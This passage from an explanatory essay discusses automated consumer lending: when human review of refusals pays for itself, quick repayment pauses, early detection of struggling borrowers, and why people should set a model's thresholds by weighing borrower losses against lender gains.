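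An unusual applicant needs a way to explain what the form left out. The lender could show her an automated provisional refusal, ask whether anything is missing, and have a person read her answer. For the $600 loan, a successful review might find a borrower with a 5% risk of default, who would earn the lender $46 on average. At $15 each, reviews would pay for themselves if about one in three led to such a loan. Reviews would rarely cover their cost on a $100 advance, so the lender could have software reassess the application with the new fact instead.

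For a borrower in difficulty, quick help can matter more than a perfect decision, though another loan is usually a poor form of help. Software should be able to grant a short pause on repayments immediately, since the lender can review it later. The lender should make the cost of the pause clear, as three months' interest on $5,000 at 20% a year is about $250. A person should handle refusals and long-term arrangements, which may depend on the borrower's health, other debts and chances of finding work.

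Software can also find borrowers who need relief before they ask. The FSB describes an unnamed bank that used machine learning to identify more than 95% of its bad small-business loans at least three months before repayment problems began. The bank contacted the businesses its system flagged, and over 80% avoided default. This is encouraging but doesn't show how much the bank helped, because 80% might have avoided default anyway.

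People should always set the model's objective and thresholds, because data can't determine how much a borrower's loss should count against the lender's gain. In the $500 example with a misreading rate of 20%, each loan earns the lender an average of $80 and costs the borrower $40. If the lender gives both amounts equal weight, the offer has a net value of $40, so the software sends it. If the lender counts each dollar the borrower loses as three, the offer has a net loss of $40, so the software doesn't send it. The EU's requirement to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest suggests that the borrower's losses should count for something, but doesn't specify how much.

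Software can help managers choose a threshold by showing how many borrowers would gain or lose at each one. Managers should also read some cases on either side of the threshold, so that they know whom the decision affects. If borrowers lose on average at every threshold that earns the lender a profit, managers should withdraw the product, which no reviewer of individual loans has the power to do.
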